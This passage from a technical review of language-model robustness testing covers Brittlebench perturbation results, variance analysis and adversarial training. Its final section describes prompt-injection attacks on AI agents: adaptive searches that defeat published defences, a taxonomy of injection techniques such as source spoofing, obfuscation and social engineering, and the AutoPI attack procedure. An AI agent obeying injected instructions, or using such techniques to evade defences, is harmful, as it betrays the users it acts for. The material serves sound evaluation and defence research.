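| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The word manipulation group contains six edits and the others contain three, which makes a large worst-case drop more likely in that group. The effects of its edits also vary widely. Claude lost 6.5 points to long runs of spaces, 4.6 to dropped function words and 4.3 to typos, but about 2 points to joined or split words and only 0.2 to spaces around punctuation. Still, every edit except the spaces around punctuation lowered Claude's score more than the worst paraphrase did.

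Paraphrasing had a mild effect on most models, and all three types of paraphrase raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by about 2 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may be more robust to rewording, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

GPT-5 was the exception, losing an average of 5.66 points to its worst type of paraphrase. That average is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points when the researchers resampled the benchmarks. The loss may not reflect a particular weakness to paraphrase, because GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points to every edit except padding. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so these results don't show how it would do at a normal setting.

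Padding appears harmless to the two commercial models but severely lowers the accuracy of some open ones. Part of the drop may again come from answers that the scoring program couldn't read, since it accepted only a letter inside a specified tag. When the prompt included worked examples, five quotation marks at each end lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%, which is below the roughly 20% to 25% expected from guessing.

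The two benchmarks with open answers raise similar doubts. On HumanEval, word manipulation lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%, largely because models copied the corrupted text into their programs. One wrote "numbe r" for "number", so its code failed even though the logic was right. On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%. Zhuo and colleagues had measured 95.6% for Qwen3 32B on unedited school mathematics problems, so a baseline of 65.1% suggests that the prompt or the scoring was already lowering the model's score.

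Such details make it hard to compare studies. *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of 68 named edits, warns that each study uses its own implementation of an edit and that small differences between implementations make the results incomparable. Published figures for Brittlebench also vary. *perturber* quotes a maximum loss of 12%, while the suite's October 2026 version, used here, reports about 21%.

### Separating difficult questions from sensitive ones

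A model's answers vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and the same question can get a right answer in one version and a wrong one in another. Romanou and colleagues separate these with the law of total variance. They score each answer Y as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and split the variance of all the scores into

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in four edited versions. V_item is the variance of the questions' average scores. V_prompt is the variance between versions of the same question, averaged over questions. If the model answers a share p of a question's versions correctly, the variance between those versions is p(1 − p).

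| Question | Typos | Quotation marks | Persona | Paraphrase | Share right | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

V_prompt is the average of the last column, 0.109. V_item is the variance of the four shares, 0.137. Their sum, 0.246, is also the variance of all 16 scores (9 of 16 are right, and 9/16 × 7/16 = 0.246). The suite's brittleness score is V_prompt divided by this total, or 0.109/0.246 = 44%.

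Edits accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. They accounted for over half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences in difficulty dominated on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have similar knowledge of the material in MMLU and GPQA and differ instead in their sensitivity to wording. Guessing is another possible cause, since a model without the relevant knowledge may pick a different option whenever the prompt changes.

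A model can have a high brittleness score even if few of its answers change. Suppose one model gets 98 of 100 questions right in every version and the other two right in half of the versions. Its brittleness is 0.005/0.0099, or 51%. A second model gets 50 questions always right, 30 always wrong and 20 right half of the time. Its answers change on ten times as many questions, but its brittleness is only 0.05/0.24, or 21%, because the questions differ much more in difficulty for this model. To compare how often models change their answers, a reader needs V_prompt as well as the ratio.

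The score also depends on the chosen edits, since harsher ones would raise it for any model. Each model answered each version only once, so V_prompt includes any variation between repeated answers to the same text. The researchers therefore treat it as an upper limit on the effect of the edits.

### Changed rankings and paired edits

Applying one edit to one benchmark changed the ranking of the six open models 63% of the time. This counts any change, even a swap between two neighbours, which leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 between the old and new orders. The average correlation after typos was 0.82, about what three such swaps would produce. With worked examples in the prompt, it was 0.95.

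The edits that lowered accuracy most were not always the ones that disturbed the rankings most. Adding line breaks at both ends of the prompt disturbed the rankings most, with an average correlation of 0.63, but it lowered Qwen3 32B's accuracy by only 2 points and slightly improved Llama 3.3 70B's. It lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 8 points. Such uneven effects can reorder models on individual benchmarks, even though the order of the six models' average scores stayed the same.

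Typos can affect models just as unevenly. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on working out what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2 7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points to random typos, while Qwen2.5 7B lost only 1.3. The test used 500 requests and one random set of typos, so the exact gap is uncertain. Typos lowered accuracy by far the most of the four edits tested. Swapping neighbouring words lowered it by about 2 points on average, and removing capital letters had no measurable effect.

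Romanou and colleagues also applied edits in pairs to MMLU questions and tested Qwen3 8B on them. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either edit did alone, and the second edit rarely cancelled the effect of the first. The order of the edits also mattered. For example, joining the words in "not all" and then splitting the result might produce "nota ll", while splitting first and then joining might produce "no tall".

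This experiment tested only Qwen3 8B on one benchmark, and that model was already unusually sensitive to quotation marks. The validity check covered only single edits. A question with both typos and missing words may have lost information that either edit alone would have preserved.

### Written reasoning and later tests

Reasoning step by step before answering might help a model recover the intended question. Romanou and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.5 questions with typos, dropped function words and extra spaces. The edits lowered its score by 2.79 points when it answered directly and by 2.38 points when it wrote out its reasoning, a difference of only 0.41 points. The edits also slightly lowered the quality of the reasoning, as rated by GPT-5.

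In the main results, the same three edits lowered Claude's score by 4.3 to 6.5 points. The reasoning experiment pooled all the questions instead of averaging over benchmarks, which may explain part of the difference. It also left out questions where the program couldn't extract an answer, so some of the loss in the main results may have come from unreadable answers.

More reasoning may even make typos more harmful. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, a later model than the GPT-5 tested in Brittlebench, after changing one character in a tenth of the words. Keyboard typos lowered its average accuracy on four benchmarks by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 points with reasoning set to high. Swapped letters lowered it by 5.0 and 8.7 points, respectively. Each benchmark had only 100 items, so the gap between 9.3 and 14.7 points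 is about 22 answers out of 400.

Some of those errors are probably invalid, because the edits could also change numbers, and a question about 84 apples has a different answer from one about 48. In the same paper's tests of smaller open models on GSM8K, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when the swapped characters affected a number, compared with 33% when they didn't. Brittlebench avoids this problem by keeping its typos out of mathematical expressions.

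In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from four families on scientific problems spread over 3 to 13 turns. Some models with higher accuracy on the unedited problems lost more accuracy on the edited ones than weaker models did. The results aren't comparable with Brittlebench's, because some of the edits introduce a false premise or remove a condition that the solution needs.

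### Why the two suites disagree

One reason is that PromptRobust's word attacks search for changes that lower the tested model's performance, whereas GPT-4o writes Brittlebench's paraphrases without any feedback from that model. The average loss on such paraphrases was 0.4 points, but the loss on the worst wording of each question could be much larger, as Cao and colleagues found with 11 wordings per request. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a paraphrase generator to find wordings that make a model give wrong facts. The harmful paraphrases were similar to the harmless ones in length and grammatical complexity, so a tester couldn't find them by choosing long or complicated sentences.

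The number of edits may partly explain why typos did less harm than word substitution in PromptRobust. Search doesn't explain it, since the typo attacks, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, search too. PromptRobust limits how far these attacks may change the instruction, and in the published example DeepWordBug altered one letter in each of two words. Brittlebench's default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo. Severity has a large effect. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, putting a typo in 30% of the words cut the average accuracy of four open models from 74% to below 40%.

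The effect of an edit also depends on whether it is in the instruction or the question. An instruction is often a single sentence and may be the model's only indication of the task. The model can still guess the word if "answer" becomes "answex", but replacing it with "address" changes the task for the whole dataset. A benchmark question usually has more context, including the answer options, and a valid paraphrase keeps the information the model needs.

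The suites also report losses in different units. GPT-5's drop of 9.3 points from an accuracy of 74.0% would be a PDR of 0.13, and Claude's worst drop would be a PDR of 0.08. ChatGPT's PDR under BERT-Attack was 0.34. The newer models' losses are smaller, but they faced random edits to questions instead of searched edits to instructions. No model appears in both suites' results, so it's unclear from the published scores whether the losses are smaller because the models are more robust or because the test is weaker.

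## Whether one kind of perturbation can stand in for the others

If a model's results on synonym swaps also showed how it handles typos, added sentences and paraphrases, tests for those other attacks would be redundant. Experiments on this question have produced conflicting results, partly because "redundant" can mean different things.

### Three meanings of redundancy

Two attack families may lower accuracy by the same average amount, rank models in the same order, or break the same items. Suppose typos break 10 of model A's 100 correct answers and 30 of model B's, while synonym swaps break 30 of A's and 10 of B's. Both families break 20 answers on average, but they rank the models in opposite order.

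Suppose that synonym swaps, like typos, break 10 of model A's answers and 30 of model B's. The two families then produce the same average drop in accuracy and the same model ranking, but B's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how many broken items the families share.

A developer estimating how much noisy input lowers performance can use a word-level suite in place of other perturbations if it causes the same average drop. A developer choosing between models can do so if it ranks them in the same order. AdvGLUE gave some support for this second use, since TextFooler ranked ten models in much the same order as typos, added text and rewording did. To support a claim about robust accuracy, though, the word-level suite would have to make the model fail on every item where the other families do.

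### Accuracy and consistency

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make the main case for redundancy in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They argue that robustness appears once a model has mastered a task, so researchers could spend less effort measuring it separately.

They tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, which range from film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Each model answered every example in 24 configurations, which combined:

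- two wordings of the prompt
- two or four worked examples
- no noise, another character in place of every space, or a random string at each end
- a temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, of 0.2 or 0.6

This gave 9 × 6 × 100 × 24 = 129,600 answers. A model counted as consistent on an example only if all 24 of its answers matched. Across model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and each extra point of accuracy was associated with about 1.05 extra points of consistency.

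Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared the models' consistency with chance. If a model had a 97% probability of answering correctly on every run, it would get all 24 runs right with probability 0.97²⁴, or 48%. On IMDB, where accuracy was 95% to 97%, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of examples. But the comparison assumes that all examples are equally hard. A model that always got 97 easy reviews out of 100 right and the three hard ones wrong would be 100% consistent, so the models may have beaten this baseline only because their errors cluster on hard examples.

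The researchers also tested whether some perturbations did more harm than others. They used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among possible causes. About 70% of the tests found no significant effect, and no factor explained more than about 0.5% of the variation on any dataset. They conclude that different types of perturbation are largely interchangeable sources of noise.

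A factor can explain little of the variation and still lower accuracy noticeably, because most of the variation comes from differences in difficulty between questions. The largest effect was on RewardBench, a set of tests for models that judge answers, where average accuracy was 73%. If a factor with two equally common settings explains 0.5% of the variation there, accuracy under the two settings differs by

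2 × √(0.005 × 0.73 × 0.27) = 0.063

or about 6 points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about the same amount to the worst edit in Brittlebench. The factor responsible, apparently the random noise, had a significant effect on four of the six datasets, while the wording of the prompt had none on any of them.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to consistency for some individual models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but their consistency was 78% and 56%. On MMLU, a 6-point gap in accuracy came with a 40-point gap in consistency.

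Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found further support in ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. Across its ten datasets, average scores and robustness correlated at 0.91, and no edit was consistently the most harmful. But on its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, 4%, and the highest robustness score, 0.63. ToRR measures robustness by how much a model's score on each item varies, so a model that is consistently wrong gets a high robustness score.

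The study reports average drops by type of perturbation. It doesn't compare how models rank under each type or show which answers each type changed. It also leaves out synonym swaps, misleading sentences and typos, and typos were among the more harmful edits in Brittlebench.

*The Wording Effect* limits its conclusions to light edits that keep the meaning. It leaves out closed models because of cost and suggests testing strong adversarial attacks in later work. High accuracy offers little protection against such attacks, as BERT's results under TextFooler show. It doesn't guarantee consistency under ordinary rewording either. Two of the nine models in *The Wording Effect*, gpt-oss-20b and Phi-4, did well on the usual wording of school mathematics problems but not across all wordings.

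### A rewriter trained on TextFooler

If two attack families exploit the same weakness, a defence built against one should also help against the other. A defence that helps against both is indirect evidence of a shared weakness, because it can do so even if the two families cause failures on different test items.

Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, tested ATINTER, a defence that uses a version of the T5 language model to rewrite each text before it reaches a classifier. They trained it to restore texts altered by TextFooler, including partly altered versions from mid-attack, and to leave unedited texts alone. The table shows the share of BERT's correct answers that stayed correct under each attack, without and with ATINTER.

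| Attack | Film-review sentences | News topics | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler (words) | 4.8% → 24.0% | 18.2% → 73.0% | 1.1% → 16.1% |
| PWWS (words) | 13.4% → 22.9% | 43.2% → 63.9% | 2.4% → 10.9% |
| BAE (words) | 33.9% → 34.2% | 84.8% → 87.3% | 19.3% → 20.4% |
| TextBugger (mixed) | 31.3% → 40.5% | 47.7% → 63.9% | 4.2% → 9.7% |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 18.6% → 25.3% | 38.9% → 49.7% | 4.2% → 9.5% |

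ATINTER was not trained on misspelt words, but it raised survival under DeepWordBug by 5 to 11 points. It barely helped against BAE, which, like TextFooler, replaces words. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because BAE, unlike TextFooler, takes its substitutes from a language model. So whether an attack edited words or characters didn't predict how well ATINTER protected against it.

The DeepWordBug result is only weak evidence of redundancy. T5 had already learned ordinary spelling in its earlier training, so some of its ability to fix typos may have nothing to do with TextFooler. Most of the attacks also still succeeded with ATINTER in place. On film-review sentences, they turned about three-quarters of the correct answers into wrong ones.

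### Adversarial training on words or characters

Adversarial training adds attacked texts to the classifier's own training data. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used it to train BERT on film-review sentences, generating the attacked texts with either Charmer or TextGrad, which uses gradients to choose replacement words. They then attacked the trained models with TextFooler and with Charmer limited to one character edit. The ± figures show the spread over five training runs.

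| Training | Accuracy on unedited text | Charmer's success | TextFooler's success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| Against Charmer | 87.2% ± 1.3 | 20.3% ± 1.2 | 95.2% ± 1.2 |
| Against TextGrad | 80.9% ± 0.6 | 67.3% ± 4.9 | 71.4% ± 3.6 |

Neither kind of training showed any benefit against the other kind of attack. Training on character edits did not protect against TextFooler, which edits words. Training on word edits raised the success rate of Charmer, a character-level attack, by 3.32 points. The researchers conclude that training on word edits harms robustness to character edits, but the increase is smaller than the spread between runs, so it could be chance.

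The model trained against TextGrad's word edits also lost accuracy on unedited text. Under Charmer's one-character attack, it classified about 26% of all sentences correctly (80.9% × 0.33), compared with 33% for the standard model (92.4% × 0.36).

In their own comparison of defences, Gupta and colleagues also found that adversarial training could make a model less robust. It reduced survival under DeepWordBug from 18.6% to 10.1% on film-review sentences, but barely changed it on news topics (38.9% to 39.7%).

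Nguyen and Le (2024), in *ADAPTERS MIXUP*, found more carry-over between families. They mainly study a defence that blends small sets of add-on weights, some trained on clean text and some on attacked text, but their results for ordinary adversarial training give a simpler comparison. The table shows accuracy on attacked texts, averaged over five tasks. The word attacks are TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and SememePSO, and the character attacks are DeepWordBug and TextBugger.

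| Attacks used in training | RoBERTa, word attacks | BERT, word attacks | RoBERTa, character attacks | BERT, character attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.7% | 50.0% | 59.3% | 50.6% |
| The attack in the test | 65.6% | 61.1% | 71.6% | 66.9% |
| Another from the same family | 60.4% | 55.0% | 65.8% | 66.6% |
| The other family | 57.4% | 56.4% | 62.6% | 59.3% |

Training on the other family raised accuracy by 3 to 9 points, compared with 11 to 16 points for training on the attack used in the test. Some of this difference arises whenever the training and test attacks differ, even within a family. Against word attacks, BERT did slightly better after training on character attacks than after training on a different word attack. Against character attacks, though, the family mattered a lot for BERT. Training on the other character attack gave almost the same benefit as training on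 the tested one, while training on word attacks gave only about half.

The table's labels overstate how far training on character attacks carries over to word attacks. Nguyen and Le let TextBugger replace words with their neighbours in a word embedding, so the models trained on "character" attacks had seen some word substitutions. Nguyen and Le also appear to have tested on stored texts, whereas Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran a new search against each trained model. A new search can find weaknesses that remain after training, which may explain why their study found no carry-over.

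Even the word attacks could not fully replace one another. When Nguyen and Le trained RoBERTa on three word attacks instead of one, its accuracy on word attacks it had not been trained on rose from 60.4% to 64.0%, but its accuracy on clean text fell from 89.9% to 86.1%.

### Models that write code

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) edited the written instructions in programming tasks. The character edits were typos, swapped letters and changes of case. The word edits inserted synonyms, replaced words with synonyms or changed word endings. The sentence edits used round-trip translation or changed the tense.

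The results cover all three levels for one small model, StarCoderBase-1B, on 161 HumanEval problems. Each cell gives the share of problems solved and, in brackets, the loss relative to the model's score on unedited instructions.

| Further training on | Unedited | Character edits | Word edits | Sentence edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 15.3% | 2.3% (85%) | 2.9% (81%) | 3.4% (78%) |
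| Unedited instructions | 21.3% | 14.3% (33%) | 18.4% (14%) | 18.9% (11%) |
| Character edits | 17.9% | 15.6% (13%) | 15.2% (15%) | 16.6% (7%) |
| Word edits | 17.1% | 14.5% (15%) | 16.5% (4%) | 16.8% (2%) |
| Sentence edits | 20.7% | 15.2% (27%) | 17.6% (15%) | 20.0% (3%) |
| All three | 20.2% | 16.6% (18%) | 18.5% (8%) | 19.2% (5%) |

Training on word edits barely improved performance under character edits. The model trained on word edits solved 14.5% of the problems under character edits, compared with 14.3% for the model trained on unedited instructions. Word training did cut the relative loss from character edits from 33% to 15%, but almost entirely because it lowered the score on unedited instructions from 21.3% to 17.1%. Training on character edits did not reduce the relative loss from word edits, which was 15% with that training and 14% without it.

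Under word edits, the model trained on unedited instructions solved more problems than the model trained on word edits. A model can therefore look robust by relative loss because it has become worse at the original task. The differences are also small. Under character edits, the gap between 14.3% and 16.6% is about four problems.

Training on unedited instructions produced by far the largest gain, raising the share of problems solved under character edits from 2.3% to 14.3%. This gain can't come from practice with typos, so it fits the argument of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues that robustness improves with skill at a task. Across all the models that Liu and colleagues tested, training on edited instructions was hardly better than training on unedited ones, with an average of 26.8% of edited problems solved compared with 26.3%.

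### Effects inside the model

Two edits could lower accuracy equally but disrupt different parts of a model's processing. *How Perturbations Propagate* compares six types of edit in small GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, using passages from Wikipedia. The table gives two measures for the smallest GPT-2 when each edit affects 30% of the text's characters, words or tokens, depending on the edit. Output change is how much of the model's continuation differs from its continuation of the clean text. Prediction loss is higher when the model gives lower probability to the tokens that come next.

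| Edit | Output change | Prediction loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 3.92 |
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Random characters changed the output most, but random tokens caused the highest prediction loss. At higher rates, character edits and typos reduced the estimated number of dimensions that GPT-2's early layers used to represent the text, while random tokens increased it.

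Some of the differences reflect how severe the edits are, because replacing 30% of characters damages far more than 30% of words. Several of the edits change the meaning, so they aren't valid perturbations for most tasks. The study did not score answers to questions, so it can't show whether edits with different internal effects cause different mistakes.

Its comparison of random edits with edits found by search avoids the problem of unequal severity. The researchers replaced tokens at the same positions either at random or with substitutes chosen by HotFlip's gradient method. At the 30% setting, prediction loss in the smallest GPT-2 was 8.5 with random tokens and 11.0 with chosen ones, and the chosen tokens did more harm in all six models. Random edits therefore can't stand in for searched ones, even when both are the same type of edit in the same places.

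### How the task changes the most harmful edit

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' short answers to science questions, then altered the answers with synonyms, typos, text-scanning errors, extra words, hyphens or paraphrases. Synonym substitution lowered grading accuracy the most. Typos and scanning errors lowered it less, and paraphrases had almost no effect or slightly improved it.

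Brittlebench also found that paraphrase is mild, but misspellings and spacing changes did the most damage to most models. Neither result establishes an order of harm that holds for all tasks. Marking, for example, requires attention to exact wording, because a student who writes "weight" for "mass" may have made a scientific error. Deng and colleagues examined two answers that the model had wrongly rejected after synonym substitution, and found that a swap could change the meaning or break the grammar. Some of the apparent loss may therefore come from answers that deserved a lower mark.

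In multiple-choice tests, a tester can also edit the list of options. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, put typos, doubled letters and missing letters into 10%, 30% or 50% of a question's words. Separately, they changed the options. In one of their examples, a model correctly answered a question about interstellar gas, then chose "All of the above" when that phrase replaced one of the wrong options.

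Changing a list of answer options can change the task, depending on which option the tester replaces. An invented example is the question "Which planet is closest to the Sun?"

| Change | Options | Intended answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars | Mercury |
| Replace a wrong option | Mercury, Venus, Earth, None of these | Mercury |
| Replace a wrong option | Mercury, Venus, Earth, All of the above | Mercury |
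| Replace a wrong option | Mercury, Venus, Both A and B, Mars | Mercury |
| Replace the right option | None of these, Venus, Earth, Mars | None of these |

Replacing a wrong option doesn't change the correct answer, so it meets the definition of a perturbation. But it may change how difficult the question is, because the new option can be more or less tempting than the old one.

Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" changes the question, because the model now has to reject every specific answer. If Mercury is removed from the options for which planet is closest to the Sun, someone who knows that Mercury is closest might reasonably choose Venus as the closest planet listed. The same ambiguity affects any question that asks for the best or most likely answer. A drop in accuracy on such items doesn't measure robustness as this report defines it.

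Kodavali and Singh also change instructions in an instruction-following test, for example by asking for four answers instead of two, and update the scoring rule to match. This tests whether a model follows a new instruction correctly, not whether it gives the same answer to an equivalent one.

### Which items the attacks break

None of these studies reports whether different families of perturbation break the same items, but some of their figures set limits on the overlap. On news topics, 18.2% of the undefended BERT's correct answers survived TextFooler and 38.9% survived DeepWordBug, so between 0% and 18.2% survived both. Testing with TextFooler alone therefore overstates robust accuracy against both attacks by at most 18.2 points, and by nothing if DeepWordBug broke only answers that TextFooler also broke.

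With the ATINTER defence in place, 73.0% of the correct answers stayed correct under TextFooler, but only 49.7% did under DeepWordBug. Between 22.7% and 49.7% stayed correct under both, so a score based on TextFooler alone overstates robustness to the two attacks together by at least 23 points. ATINTER was trained on TextFooler, the suite's own attack, and adding it made TextFooler results a less accurate guide to robustness against the other family of attacks.

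Training a model to resist character changes may not protect it from word substitutions. After BERT was trained against Charmer, one-character attacks caused errors on only 20% of the examples it had classified correctly, while TextFooler, which substitutes words, still caused errors on 95%. Charmer also caused errors on many QNLI examples that Llama 2, with no special defence, had still classified correctly under TextFooler.

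## AutoPI and coverage against an adaptive attacker

In a prompt injection, the attacker adds a new request, whereas the attacks described so far try to make the model answer the user's own request wrongly. The target is usually an agent, a language model that can take actions for a user, such as sending emails or editing files. The attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the agent reads, and the attack succeeds if the agent follows them.

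An injection doesn't change the correct response, because the agent should still do what the user asked. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences also left the right answer unchanged, but they contained no instructions, and any wrong answer counted as a failure. An injection succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, so an agent that ignores the injected text but does the user's task badly has still resisted it. Many benchmarks use a program to check whether the attacker's goal was met, for instance by looking for a payment to the attacker's account.

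Whether a piece of text is an injection depends on its context as well as its wording, as Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context*. Suppose a document tells its reader to send a finished report to a certain address. That sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only part of the content if the user asked for a summary. A test item therefore has to specify both the user's task and the injected text.

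### Static and adaptive tests

Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and most attack success rates exceeded 90%. Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero, using fixed attacks or weak searches.

One of these defences was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with a genetic search in which a language model suggested changes to earlier attempts. The lowest success rates were 71% against PIGuard, which tries to detect injections, and 76% against MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a different task and compares its actions in the two runs. The rate against MELON rose to 95% when the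 attacker knew how the defence worked.

These figures show that the defences can fail, but not how much effort an attacker would need. The researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. The automated search was also weaker than human attackers, succeeding 69% of the time on a selected subset of tests where the participants in a competition with over 500 people collectively succeeded every time.

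A static test can also exaggerate an improvement. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a defence that trains an agent to check whether each action serves the user's task. Adding this reasoning to ordinary adversarial training cut the success rate of fixed attacks by nearly four-fifths, from 19.6% to 4.2%. Against a genetic search, the rate fell by less than a third, from 40.0% to 27.5%.

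Fixed tests become less useful over time, partly because developers train models to resist the published attacks. AgentDojo's standard attack now succeeds in 10.4% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and in 4.1% of a smaller sample against Claude Haiku 5.5. Automated attackers also become less effective. *ASPIRE* (2026) reports that three earlier methods succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against recent strong models.

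### A taxonomy of injections

Attackers who face a live defence also use different techniques from those in fixed benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, measured this with PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text rather than by where it appears or what the attacker wants. Each of its six classes covers one part of the text that an attacker can change without changing the request.

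The table shows how often each class appears in 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and in 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. Most templates belong to more than one class.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Benchmarks | Competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 | 99% | 99% |
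| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | 5 | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | 8 | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 4 | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 3 | 8% | 12% |

Obfuscation was rare in the benchmarks but common in the competition. These frequencies reflect how often attackers tried it rather than how often it worked, since only about 2% of the distinct competition entries achieved their goal. They also come from only one type of assistant.

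Character edits and rewording, which make up much of the suites for ordinary tasks, are two of the eight obfuscation techniques. A suite of synonym swaps would cover only part of one of the 34 techniques. AgentDojo and three other benchmarks that researchers often use to evaluate defences for agents each contain only two to four of the six classes.

### How AutoPI searches

AutoPI (November 2026), also by Damianakis and Psounis, uses this taxonomy to direct an adaptive attack. The version of the taxonomy it uses divides the 34 techniques into 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, AutoPI works through three stages:

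1. It tries one fixed attack, normally the benchmark's own.
2. A language model writes one attempt for each of the 132 sub-techniques.
3. For each attempt that failed, the model diagnoses the failure and writes up to three new versions that keep the same sub-technique.

The search stops at the first success or after at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts. It needs no access to the target's weights and no training, so a tester can run it on a commercial model.

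### Success rate and technique coverage

For AutoPI and the attackers compared with it, the success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. Technique coverage is the share of techniques in the taxonomy that work in at least one scenario. The two can differ widely, as in this invented example with ten scenarios and five techniques, A to E.

| | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked | Success rate | Technique coverage |
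| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First attacker | 9 | A | 90% | 20% |
| Second attacker | 4 | A, B, C, D | 40% | 80% |

If the developer trains the model to resist technique A, the first attacker's success rate drops to zero and the model looks secure, although B, C and D may still work.

*ASPIRE* found a similar split in practice, according to figures that Damianakis and Psounis quote. A search that only refined known attacks succeeded more often than one that only explored new ones (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

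An adaptive search can also miss a technique that would have worked well. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker used only one form of structural spoofing, the model withstood it in 36% of scenarios. The general search therefore made the model look safer than it was.

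Technique coverage counts only the techniques that succeed, while the coverage of a test suite includes every technique it tries. Low technique coverage can therefore mean that the attacker tried few kinds of technique or that the model was robust. The measure also counts a technique that worked once the same as one that worked hundreds of times.

### Results on Qwen and Claude

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three recent adaptive attackers on 949 AgentDojo scenarios, using Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance, Climbing the Hill trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo has a language model optimise its attacks. The success rates below are for roughly equal amounts of compute, including training. The technique counts come from longer runs of those three attackers.

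| Attacker | Techniques that worked | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoPI, full search | 31 of 34 (91%) | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, refining the benchmark's attack only | 20 of 34 (59%) | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 of 34 (65%) | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 of 34 (62%) | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | 21 of 34 (62%) | Not run on every scenario |
| Benchmark's fixed attack | 5 of 34 (15%) | 10.4% |

AutoPI's full search found working attacks for the most techniques but broke only about half as many scenarios as Climbing the Hill. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority. The two AutoPI rows show the same trade-off, since refining one strong attack broke more scenarios than the full search but with fewer techniques.

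Some of AutoPI's lead in coverage comes from techniques that rarely worked. In random samples of 98 successes per attacker, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. Its lead over PIMiner is nine techniques when all successes are counted, but only 2.5 in these equal-sized samples.

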